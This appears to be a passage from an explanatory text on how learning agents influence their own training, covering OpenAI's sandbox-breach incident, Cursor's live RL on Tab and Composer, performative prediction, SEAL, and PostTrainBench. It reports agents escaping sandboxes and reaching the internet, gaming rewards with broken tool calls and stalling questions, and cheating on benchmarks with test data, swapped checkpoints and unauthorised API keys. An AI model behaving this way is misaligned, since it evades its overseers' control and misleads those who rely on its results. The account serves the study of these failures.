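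The agent sent the chatbot at least 20 queries. One asked for the capital of France, which looks more like a test of the connection than an attempt at the task. The monitoring system raised an alarm, and a reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand.

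OpenAI said that the existing reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. The agent therefore went online even though it had no reward to gain by doing so. Such a penalty takes effect only when the trainer updates the weights after the rollout, so it can make the next attempt less likely but can't undo a query the agent has already sent. It also works only for violations that the scoring catches, and the REALab agents that trained against a tampering detector learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had gone online.

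An agent that correctly recognises the source of its task, such as BrowseComp, may be able to look up the answer. Unless the trainer penalises this, recognising training tasks can increase the agent's reward. In Breakout, by contrast, knowing that the game was a training task would not have helped an agent hit the ball.

In its safety case, a written argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. After the incident, the company paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

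News reports differ on what prompted the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked it to a disclosure from the same day, 25 September, that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while gathering information from federal websites. In the passage of its report that IANS quotes, OpenAI links the decision to the training run. The two explanations are compatible, since both concern agents that did things on the internet that nobody had asked for.

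OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked, after a pause that it counts as 11 days, starting from the incident. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that the agents had found unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in its own services. These weaknesses let them leave sandboxes, move between systems, communicate across isolation boundaries and reach the live internet. OpenAI also said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, and that it had repaired what the agents found.

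The ability to move between systems matters most for the Cartesian boundary, because an agent would need it to get from a sandbox to a trainer. OpenAI's statement does not describe any agent reaching a trainer, in either the exercise or the September run. No agent in these accounts was assigned to run training, which would have given it legitimate access to the weights.

Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations said on 22 October that they had not verified the fixes.

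## A coding assistant trained on its live users

The platform deletes a sandbox after one rollout. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, has also trained models on people using the editor for their own work. These users' projects continue after each rollout, so the model's changes are still there when its next version arrives.

### Rewards from the Tab key

The first of these models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of its reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward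 for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore gets more reward by showing nothing when p is below 25 percent.

Cursor trains Tab with the REINFORCE gradient. The state s is the user's codebase, which comes from a distribution P(s), and R(s, a) is the reward for action a. The gradient is only valid for actions chosen with the current weights, so Cursor has to deploy each new checkpoint and wait for people to respond to it. In September 2025, one round of this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

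The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher. If the 28 percent is a relative increase and people made the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement then came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

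Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which can search a codebase, edit files and run terminal commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trained it on live use in March 2026:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
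3. The trainer updates all the weights.
4. Engineers' test suites check the new weights for significant regressions. One of them, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own staff.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions of Composer in a day. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August, and the process may have changed.

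Cursor tested this training on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

The assistant is trained on live users because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. Even the computer is hard to simulate perfectly. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's published interview, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that a model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake. Training on live users takes place in the same environment as deployment, so the model has no such difference to detect.

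### The broken tool call

Jackson and colleagues report two ways Composer learned to exploit this process. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read a file or use the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by emitting broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Discarding an example looks neutral, but it isn't. Without a baseline, the trainer estimates the gradient from N examples as

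ĝ = (1/N) Σ rᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

Discarding a broken call is equivalent to giving it a reward of 0, because either way the call adds nothing to the sum. If the trainer divides by the number of examples it kept instead of N, the gradient gets longer but points in the same direction.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns +1 and failure −1. An honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so on any task the model is more likely to fail than not, a broken call, with a reward of 0, is better than an attempt.

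The discarded examples don't have to appear in the data for this to happen. Suppose the model attempts a hard task with probability 0.5 and otherwise emits a broken call, and that attempts succeed 20 percent of the time. With one parameter, as in the earlier examples, ∇log π is 0.5 for an attempt, and the expected gradient is

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1)) = −0.15

The failures make attempts less likely, and since the probabilities have to sum to 1, broken calls become more likely.

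The result changes if the trainer subtracts a baseline b from every reward it keeps, because discarding an example is then equivalent to giving it a reward of b. If b is 0.4, the average reward over a mixture of easy and hard tasks, a broken call is worth more than an attempt whenever p is below 0.7, which makes the problem worse. If b is instead the average reward of the remaining attempts at the same task, those attempts have an average advantage of 0, so training no longer pushes the model towards broken calls, but it doesn't discourage them either.

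Cursor could use such a baseline in simulation. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy gradient there that uses several attempts at each prompt. A live user normally makes a request once and sees one answer, so there is no group of attempts to average. Jackson and colleagues do not say which baseline, if any, the live training used.

They solved this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the illustration, a reward of −1 for a broken call would remove its advantage, because any attempt with some chance of success has a higher expected reward. With a reward of −0.5, broken calls would still be the better choice on tasks with p below 0.25.

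For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a more precise correction. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the trainer inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point in the transcript. It then trains the model towards what the model would have written after reading the reminder. This corrects the faulty turn directly, whereas a reward for the whole rollout also changes the turns around it.

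The same reasoning applies to other pipelines that discard rollouts. If a framework drops every rollout in which the sandbox crashes, and its trainer uses no baseline, a policy that will probably fail a task does better by crashing the sandbox. Some developers also exclude rollouts that exceed the maximum length. Cursor kept them in Composer 2's simulated training after small tests showed no benefit from excluding them. It also cites earlier work in which excluding them made outputs grow too quickly.

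Composer escaped the negative rewards without altering any code. The filter was out of the agent's reach and processed broken calls exactly as its designers had specified, but training credited the agent for triggering it. To use broken calls mainly on tasks it would fail, Composer had to pick up on features that predicted its own failure, which is something like self-knowledge. Jain similarly presumes that Tab's network learns to estimate the chance that a user will accept its suggestion.

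Cursor deliberately gave Tab the same option. Tab gets a reward of 0 for showing nothing, because Cursor wants it to show nothing when it would probably be wrong. Cursor accidentally gave Composer this option too by discarding broken calls, but a user who asks for a bug fix expects an attempt.

### Questions instead of edits

The second failure is harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a turn without an edit could not be penalised for bad code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward function, "the incentive never reverses". The share of turns with edits would have dropped steeply if they had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

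They don't describe the quirk, but a reward that ignores the time users spend answering questions would have this effect. In the illustration above, suppose an edit has a 40 percent chance of being right, which makes it worth −0.2. One question would raise the chance to 70 percent and the edit's value to 0.4, and a second would raise them to 75 percent and 0.5. If the reward has no deduction for questions, the model does best to ask both, and to keep asking as long as the answers help at all. If 0.2 is deducted per question for the user's time, the first is still worth asking, but the second isn't, because it adds only 0.1 to the edit's value.

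Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk with live users but harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done, so each attempt to exploit the reward works as a bug report. This is true only if someone learns of the users' annoyance, and with the broken calls, the pipeline discarded the examples that would have recorded it. Measuring how many edits stay in the codebase has a similar weakness. If the measure is a share of all edits, a model can raise it by making only safe ones.

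### Users who carry on

In simulation, Cursor gives each rollout its own container, but a live user's codebase carries over from one checkpoint to the next. If Composer writes a clumsy function in the morning, the afternoon's checkpoint has to work with it. A user who was unhappy with one version may also ask the next for smaller changes or check its edits more carefully. The data for each update therefore reflect the effects of earlier checkpoints. This is auto-induced distributional shift, which Krueger and colleagues studied in their simulated news service.

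The longer Cursor waits for feedback, the more of an edit's consequences the reward can reflect. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a reward based on that response can't include problems the edit causes the following week. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. The reward would then include later consequences. Cursor might also deploy a new checkpoint between the edit and the user's response, and the reward for the old weights would then partly depend on what the new weights did.

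Cursor updates the weights, runs the tests and decides whether to deploy, all on its own systems. Composer influences these steps only through the data it generates and its test results. The reward computation is more exposed to Composer because it begins with software in the user's editor, on a machine where Composer may be running terminal commands. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit any stage from data collection to the reward logic. In both failures they report, the model exploited the rules and did not tamper with the recording software.

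*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, points out that updating a model's parameters changes where its data come from only when the updated model is deployed. A checkpoint that fails Cursor's tests is not deployed, so it has no effect on users.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of learning under these conditions. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with weights θ.

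Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on an example z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all models. Companies more often train on the data from the last model, deploy the result and repeat, as Cursor does. In its idealised form, this retraining sets θₜ₊₁ to the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ). A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data produces the same model.

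Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability of heads is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Under squared-error loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

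Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value of 0.25. The optimal value is about 0.33.

| Model | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts the coin's bias accurately, while the optimal model overstates it, because overstating it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

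### What retraining leaves out

The gradient of the performative risk shows where the difference comes from. If p(z; θ) is the probability of z under D(θ), the gradient has two parts, both averaged over D(θ):

∇PR(θ) = E[ ∇ℓ(z; θ) ] + E[ ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ) ]

The first part measures how the loss would change if the model changed and the data stayed the same. The second measures how the loss would change because the model alters the data. Retraining treats the data from θₜ as fixed, so it uses only the first part. At the coin's stable point, the first part is 0 and the second is −0.1, so raising θ further would reduce the loss, but retraining leaves θ where it is. The trainer in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy also left out the second part when it held the copy's policy fixed.

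Tab's policy gradient omits the equivalent term. If users' codebases depend on earlier suggestions, P(s) becomes P(s; θ), and the full gradient also contains E[ R(s, a) ∇log P(s; θ) ]. Tab therefore gets credit when a user accepts a suggestion, but not for making the user's code more predictable, even though that would raise the accept rate later. Tab may still make code more predictable, but only by accident.

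### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that idealised retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

- The data respond only moderately to the model. If the weights move by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd, measured by how far its probability has to travel.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in θ by at least some amount γ everywhere.
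- The loss is smooth, so its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the weights or the data.

Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, because each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, the distance falls to a fifth of its previous value each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that engineers have to stop at some threshold, since retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit.

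If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

The theorem does not cover Composer, because the loss of a deep neural network is not strongly convex in its weights. The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model twice would produce the same data, but Cursor's users remember earlier versions and keep their code.

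*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes most of these restrictions by allowing a mixture of models. The result applies to no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable however the data change in response to the deployed model. A version of the result also covers data that depend on every earlier model.

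In the alternating example, a developer could retrain on all past data instead of only the last batch. The predictions would then hover around 1/2, and the outcomes would be 0 about half the time. An equal mixture of the predictions 0.49 and 0.51 has an average loss of 0.2601, while the best single prediction for the same outcomes has an average loss of 0.25. Retraining on only the last batch produces an equal mixture of 0 and 1, which has an average loss of 1.

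Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining finds when the model's influence is strong. Suppose a video's watch time is αf* + βf, where f* is its quality and f is the platform's own prediction, which affects how prominently it displays the video. With a penalty δ on large predictions, each round of retraining gives

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

If α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and δ is 0, the gap between prediction and quality shrinks by a tenth each round, so about 12 percent of it remains after 20 rounds. If β is 2 instead, the predictions grow without limit. Adding a penalty of δ = 2 makes them settle at a tenth of f*, so they are the wrong size but still rank the videos correctly.

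The ranking depends on the platform influencing every video equally. Suppose two videos have quality 1 and 0.8, with β equal to 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second. If α is 0.1 and there is no penalty, then under Hardt's formula for unequal influence the predictions settle at 0.2 and 0.4, so the worse video ranks first.

Hardt applies similar algebra to language models that train partly on their own output, as a coding model does if it learns from codebases it helped to write. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the real distribution falls by a tenth per round. If developers also keep all the old generated data, the distance falls more slowly, roughly as t^−0.1 after t rounds. These results assume unlimited data, so they leave out the sampling errors that build up in real training.

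Stability does not guarantee a good outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated, so that events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose predicting 50 percent makes an event 50 percent likely and predicting 100 percent makes it certain. Both predictions are calibrated, but the first has the largest squared error possible for a calibrated prediction and the second has none.

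In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of D(θ) is an MDP whose transitions and rewards depend on the deployed policy. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods hold these fixed during each round of training and reach a stable policy that is generally suboptimal. The paper's goal is an algorithm that finds the optimal policy instead, which requires giving the policy credit for its effect on the environment. A coding assistant's environment includes its users, so training it this way would also reward it for changing what they ask for or making them easier to satisfy.

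## Models that write their own updates and agents that train other models

Composer influences its next weights only indirectly, through its users' responses. In SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), the model's action is to write the training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) calls what the model writes a self-edit. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, and the copy's later performance determines the reward.

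### Two nested loops

An inner loop changes the copies and an outer loop changes the model that writes the self-edits:

1. The program draws a context C, such as a passage of text, and a test τ, such as a set of questions about the passage.
2. The model, with weights θ, reads C and writes several self-edits.
3. For each self-edit, the program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model, which gives new weights θ′. This is the inner loop.
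4. Each copy takes the test, and its result becomes the reward r for the self-edit that produced it.
5. The outer loop changes θ so that the rewarded self-edits become more probable. The next round starts from these weights, not from any of the copies.

The reward depends on θ as well as on the self-edit. If the model already knows the facts in a passage, there is little to improve, so a self-edit that earned a reward early in training may earn none later. Zweiger and colleagues therefore define the state of the decision problem as (C, θ), although the policy observes only C. The designers had to include the weights in the state here, unlike in the office robot's MDP. Old records become misleading as θ changes, so the program scores every self-edit with the current weights.

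PPO and GRPO turned out to be unstable on this problem. Zweiger and colleagues instead used a simpler method that sets r to 1 for a self-edit that improved its copy and 0 otherwise, and then fine-tunes θ on the self-edits with a reward of 1. (For passages of text, only the best self-edit in each group gets the 1.) With N contexts and M self-edits per context, this follows the gradient

ĝ = (1/NM) Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇log π(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ; θ)

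This is the REINFORCE gradient with self-edits as actions. Since r depends directly on θ, the full gradient has a second term, which measures how changing the starting weights would change what a copy learns from the same self-edit. Zweiger and colleagues can't differentiate r, so they treat it as fixed, which drops this term. The outer loop therefore improves the self-edits but does not directly adjust θ to make the copies learn more from them.

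### What SEAL learned

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, had to learn facts from short passages and then answer questions about them without seeing the text. Each self-edit was a list of a passage's implications. The final model came from two rounds of the outer loop, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage at a time and on 200 passages together.

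| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Most of the gain over training on the passage alone is available without SEAL's outer loop, since data written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, worked almost as well on single passages. The outer loop taught the small model to write data of that quality, including longer and more detailed lists. Asking the model for longer self-edits also helped, though outer-loop training still added a similar margin.

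A second experiment used ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The self-edit specified how to vary the examples, which learning rate to use, how many passes to make and which tokens to train on. Once trained by the outer loop, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved the puzzle after 72.5 percent of its self-edits, compared with 20 percent before that training and 0 percent without any fine-tuning. The test had eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so the first two rates represent 29 and 8 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best hand-made settings.

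In a further test, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, let it update its weights after each one, and kept re-testing it on the earlier passages. Accuracy on those declined gradually but did not collapse. The reward helps explain this forgetting, because it covers only questions about the current passage. If two self-edits teach the new facts equally well, they earn the same reward, even if one erases half of the earlier facts and the other erases none. The erasure is an uncredited effect of an action on the model's own weights. Zweiger and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for lost knowledge from the reward, which would make the erasure a credited effect.

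### The boundary one level up

In Breakout, the policy gradient gave an action no credit for improving the next weights. SEAL gives a self-edit that credit, but only for the copy's weights θ′. The outer update also changes the model, making it more likely to write self-edits like the ones that worked, but SEAL doesn't reward a self-edit for how this change affects later ones.

In the passage experiment, the model only supplies data that the inner update is meant to process, so by the strict definition it cannot reach even the inner update. In the ARC experiment, the model's choice of learning rate and tokens alters how the inner update works. In both experiments, a self-edit cannot change the outer update, the code that computes the reward, or the questions in τ. The program also restores θ before every new attempt, so a self-edit with a ruinous learning rate damages only one copy of the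 model. That self-edit earns a reward of 0, which the outer loop ignores instead of punishing.

Computing time and data limit how far this scales. Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to train and test a model, so scoring the 250 self-edits of one round one after another would take between two and three hours. Every passage also needs a set of questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That would remove the need for labelled data, but it would also let the model raise its reward by writing questions about whatever its self-edits teach best, unless someone checked the questions.

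Like the earlier SEAL, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model choose only data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. The paper defines a self-edit more broadly, as an executable procedure for updating a system, which could in principle be arbitrary code that changes the weights, the way the model runs or the software around it. If self-edits were arbitrary code, engineers would have to isolate the outer loop to keep it out of the model's reach, as they isolate a trainer from a sandbox.

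### Agents that post-train small models

A coding agent with a GPU can write that arbitrary code, although in the published tests so far it trains a different model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant.

Each run gives the agent one of four base models, one of seven benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. The agent has to produce a checkpoint that scores as high as possible on the benchmark. It may not train on the test questions, modify the evaluation code or substitute a different model. If a language model judge flags a run for contaminated data or a substituted model, the run receives the untrained base model's score.

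In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a training script, and added a filter to remove examples that resembled the test questions. Its first training job, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7 percent of the problems. When it trained again on 30,000 examples, the score rose to 37.3 percent. The base model had solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried it on. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

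The best agent overall was Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives percentages averaged over the four base models.

| | Weighted average | Function calling | Graduate-level science | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 22.6 | 5.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 25.5 | 5.0 |
| Official post-trained versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 36.2 | 29.2 |

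About a quarter of the agent's improvement comes from raising the base models to the level of random guessing on the science questions. Guessing would score 25 percent, but the base models score less because they often fail to answer in the required format. These questions make up about 22 percent of the average, which weights each benchmark by the inverse of the gap between the official and base versions. The progress on function calling, where a model has to write a correct command for a tool, is more substantial. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on this test, compared with 67 percent for Google's official version, although Google was training a general assistant and the agent only had to pass one test.

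The agents have improved since. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the average of Qwen3-4B, one of the base models, from 4.5 to 36.5. The official version averages 44.8, so Codex closed 79 percent of the gap, whereas Opus 4.6 closed 36 percent across all four models. Results also depend on the software around the agent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 in OpenAI's command-line program and 7.7 in an open-source one. *AutoTrainess* (2026) found that agents given an interface with ready-made procedures for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation consistently beat plain command-line agents.

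Rank and colleagues also observed that agents sometimes broke the rules by training on the test set, downloading an official post-trained checkpoint instead of making their own, or using API keys they had found to generate data without permission.

PostTrainBench only measures agents, but its scoring rule could encourage cheating if a developer used it as a training reward. Suppose an honest run scores 23.2, an undetected swap for the official model scores 51.1, and a detected swap gets the base score of 7.5. If the judge catches a fraction d of the swaps, the average score from cheating is (1 − d) × 51.1 + d × 7.5, which exceeds 23.2 whenever d is below 0.64. If detected cheating scored 0 instead, the judge would need to catch only about 55 percent of swaps to remove the advantage. Unauthorised use of the API keys is a separate problem, because the judge looks only for contaminated data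 and substituted models.

An agent in this benchmark controls the small model's gradient update, checkpoints and, if it uses reinforcement learning, rewards. None of these operations affects the weights of the agent's own model, which is served over the network as it would be to a paying customer. The small model is trained much as it would be in ordinary training, except that another model wrote the training code.

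### Work on successor models

Developers use the same kinds of agent to work on the models that will replace those agents. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

"Leads" is AL4 on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, at AL3 Claude "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building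 AI surging*, a system at AL5 would have to identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A model that overestimates how much of a task Claude did would inflate the figure, and an error shared by successive Claude models could distort the trend. Because the 26 percent is a share of work, it doesn't show how much Claude contributed to the quality of the next model.

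Supervision also relies heavily on software. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to a person. The employee who assigned a task can still inspect its result, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

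OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. The agents write code, monitor training runs and fix infrastructure, but very little of the text they produce is high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

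OpenAI warns that these numbers don't translate directly into faster progress, since research also depends on compute and on the steps that agents do badly. In November, researchers at METR, an outside organization, concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

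In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold for automated research, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

### Credit across model generations

Suppose an agent with weights θₙ edits the code that will train its successor, θₙ₊₁. The agent can then change how the successor's rewards and gradient updates are computed, subject to any review of the edit. Whether training credits the agent for the effect depends on what the company does with the record of the work session.

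If nobody trains on the record, the agent gets no credit, and θₙ stays the same whether the agent improves the successor or ruins it.

If the company does reinforcement learning on such sessions, it would most easily score them by their immediate results, such as whether tests pass or a reviewer accepts the change. Suppose a careless edit passes the tests 95 percent of the time and lowers the successor's eventual score by two points, while a careful edit passes 90 percent of the time and does no damage. If the agent starts out choosing each half the time, the expected gradient for the careless edit, with one parameter as before, is

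0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.90 = 0.0125

Training therefore makes the careless edit more likely. If the reward also fell by 0.05 for every point the successor lost, the careless edit would receive 0.85 and the gradient would be −0.0125.

The second reward applies SEAL's reward to a whole successor. Zweiger and colleagues describe a version that fits this case, in which a teacher model writes the self-edits, a separate student learns from them, and the teacher is rewarded for the student's improvement. The method is harder to use at full size. SEAL could score 250 copies in one round, but a company produces few full-size successors, and thousands of agents may have worked on each. The company may also have stopped training θₙ by the time the successor has a score. It could train θₙ₊₁ on the old sessions instead, but a different model wrote them under different conditions. Zweiger and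 colleagues discarded old records because of this kind of staleness.

A cheaper way to give agents credit for training other models would be to reward an agent for the score of a small model that it trains within a few hours, as in PostTrainBench, where the GPU time for one run costs up to about $30. The agent might carry over habits learned this way to its work on the real successor, including any cheating that the judge missed, even if it was never scored on that successor.

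Agents can also shape later models without any credit assignment. If engineers select an agent's good transcripts and train its successor to imitate them, the successor acquires the agent's habits along with its skills. This selection works like the copying step in population-based training, except that engineers' judgement replaces the score.

It is unclear from public information which of these arrangements developers use for their own research agents. Cursor has described training Composer on real work sessions, but it scored them by users' responses. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at researchers' tasks. A trainer could use such judgements as a reward, but in its post OpenAI describes them only as a measurement and does not say whether the sessions become training data.

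## Formal proposals that place the learner inside its environment

An agent that edits its successor's training code affects weights that an ordinary MDP leaves out. Adding them to the formal model is easy. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an MDP assumes the policy doesn't change while in use, and that including changes to the policy in the state restores the Markov property. SEAL's designers did much the same when they put θ into the state. But a larger state doesn't specify how an agent should plan when events can change the way it chooses, or how it could learn about a world that contains its own learning process. Four proposals published between 2021 and 2025 address these problems, and two of them start from AIXI.

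### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, has unlimited computing power. At each step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. A hypothesis ν about the world is a rule that gives the probability of a series of percepts for any series of actions. AIXI mixes all the hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below:

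ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m)

The weight w(ν) is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI then chooses the action

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m)

Here m is the last step of the plan. Each sum runs over the possible percepts at one step, and each maximum picks the best action at the next. AIXI calculates the expected total reward of every first action, assuming it will act as well as possible at every later step, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

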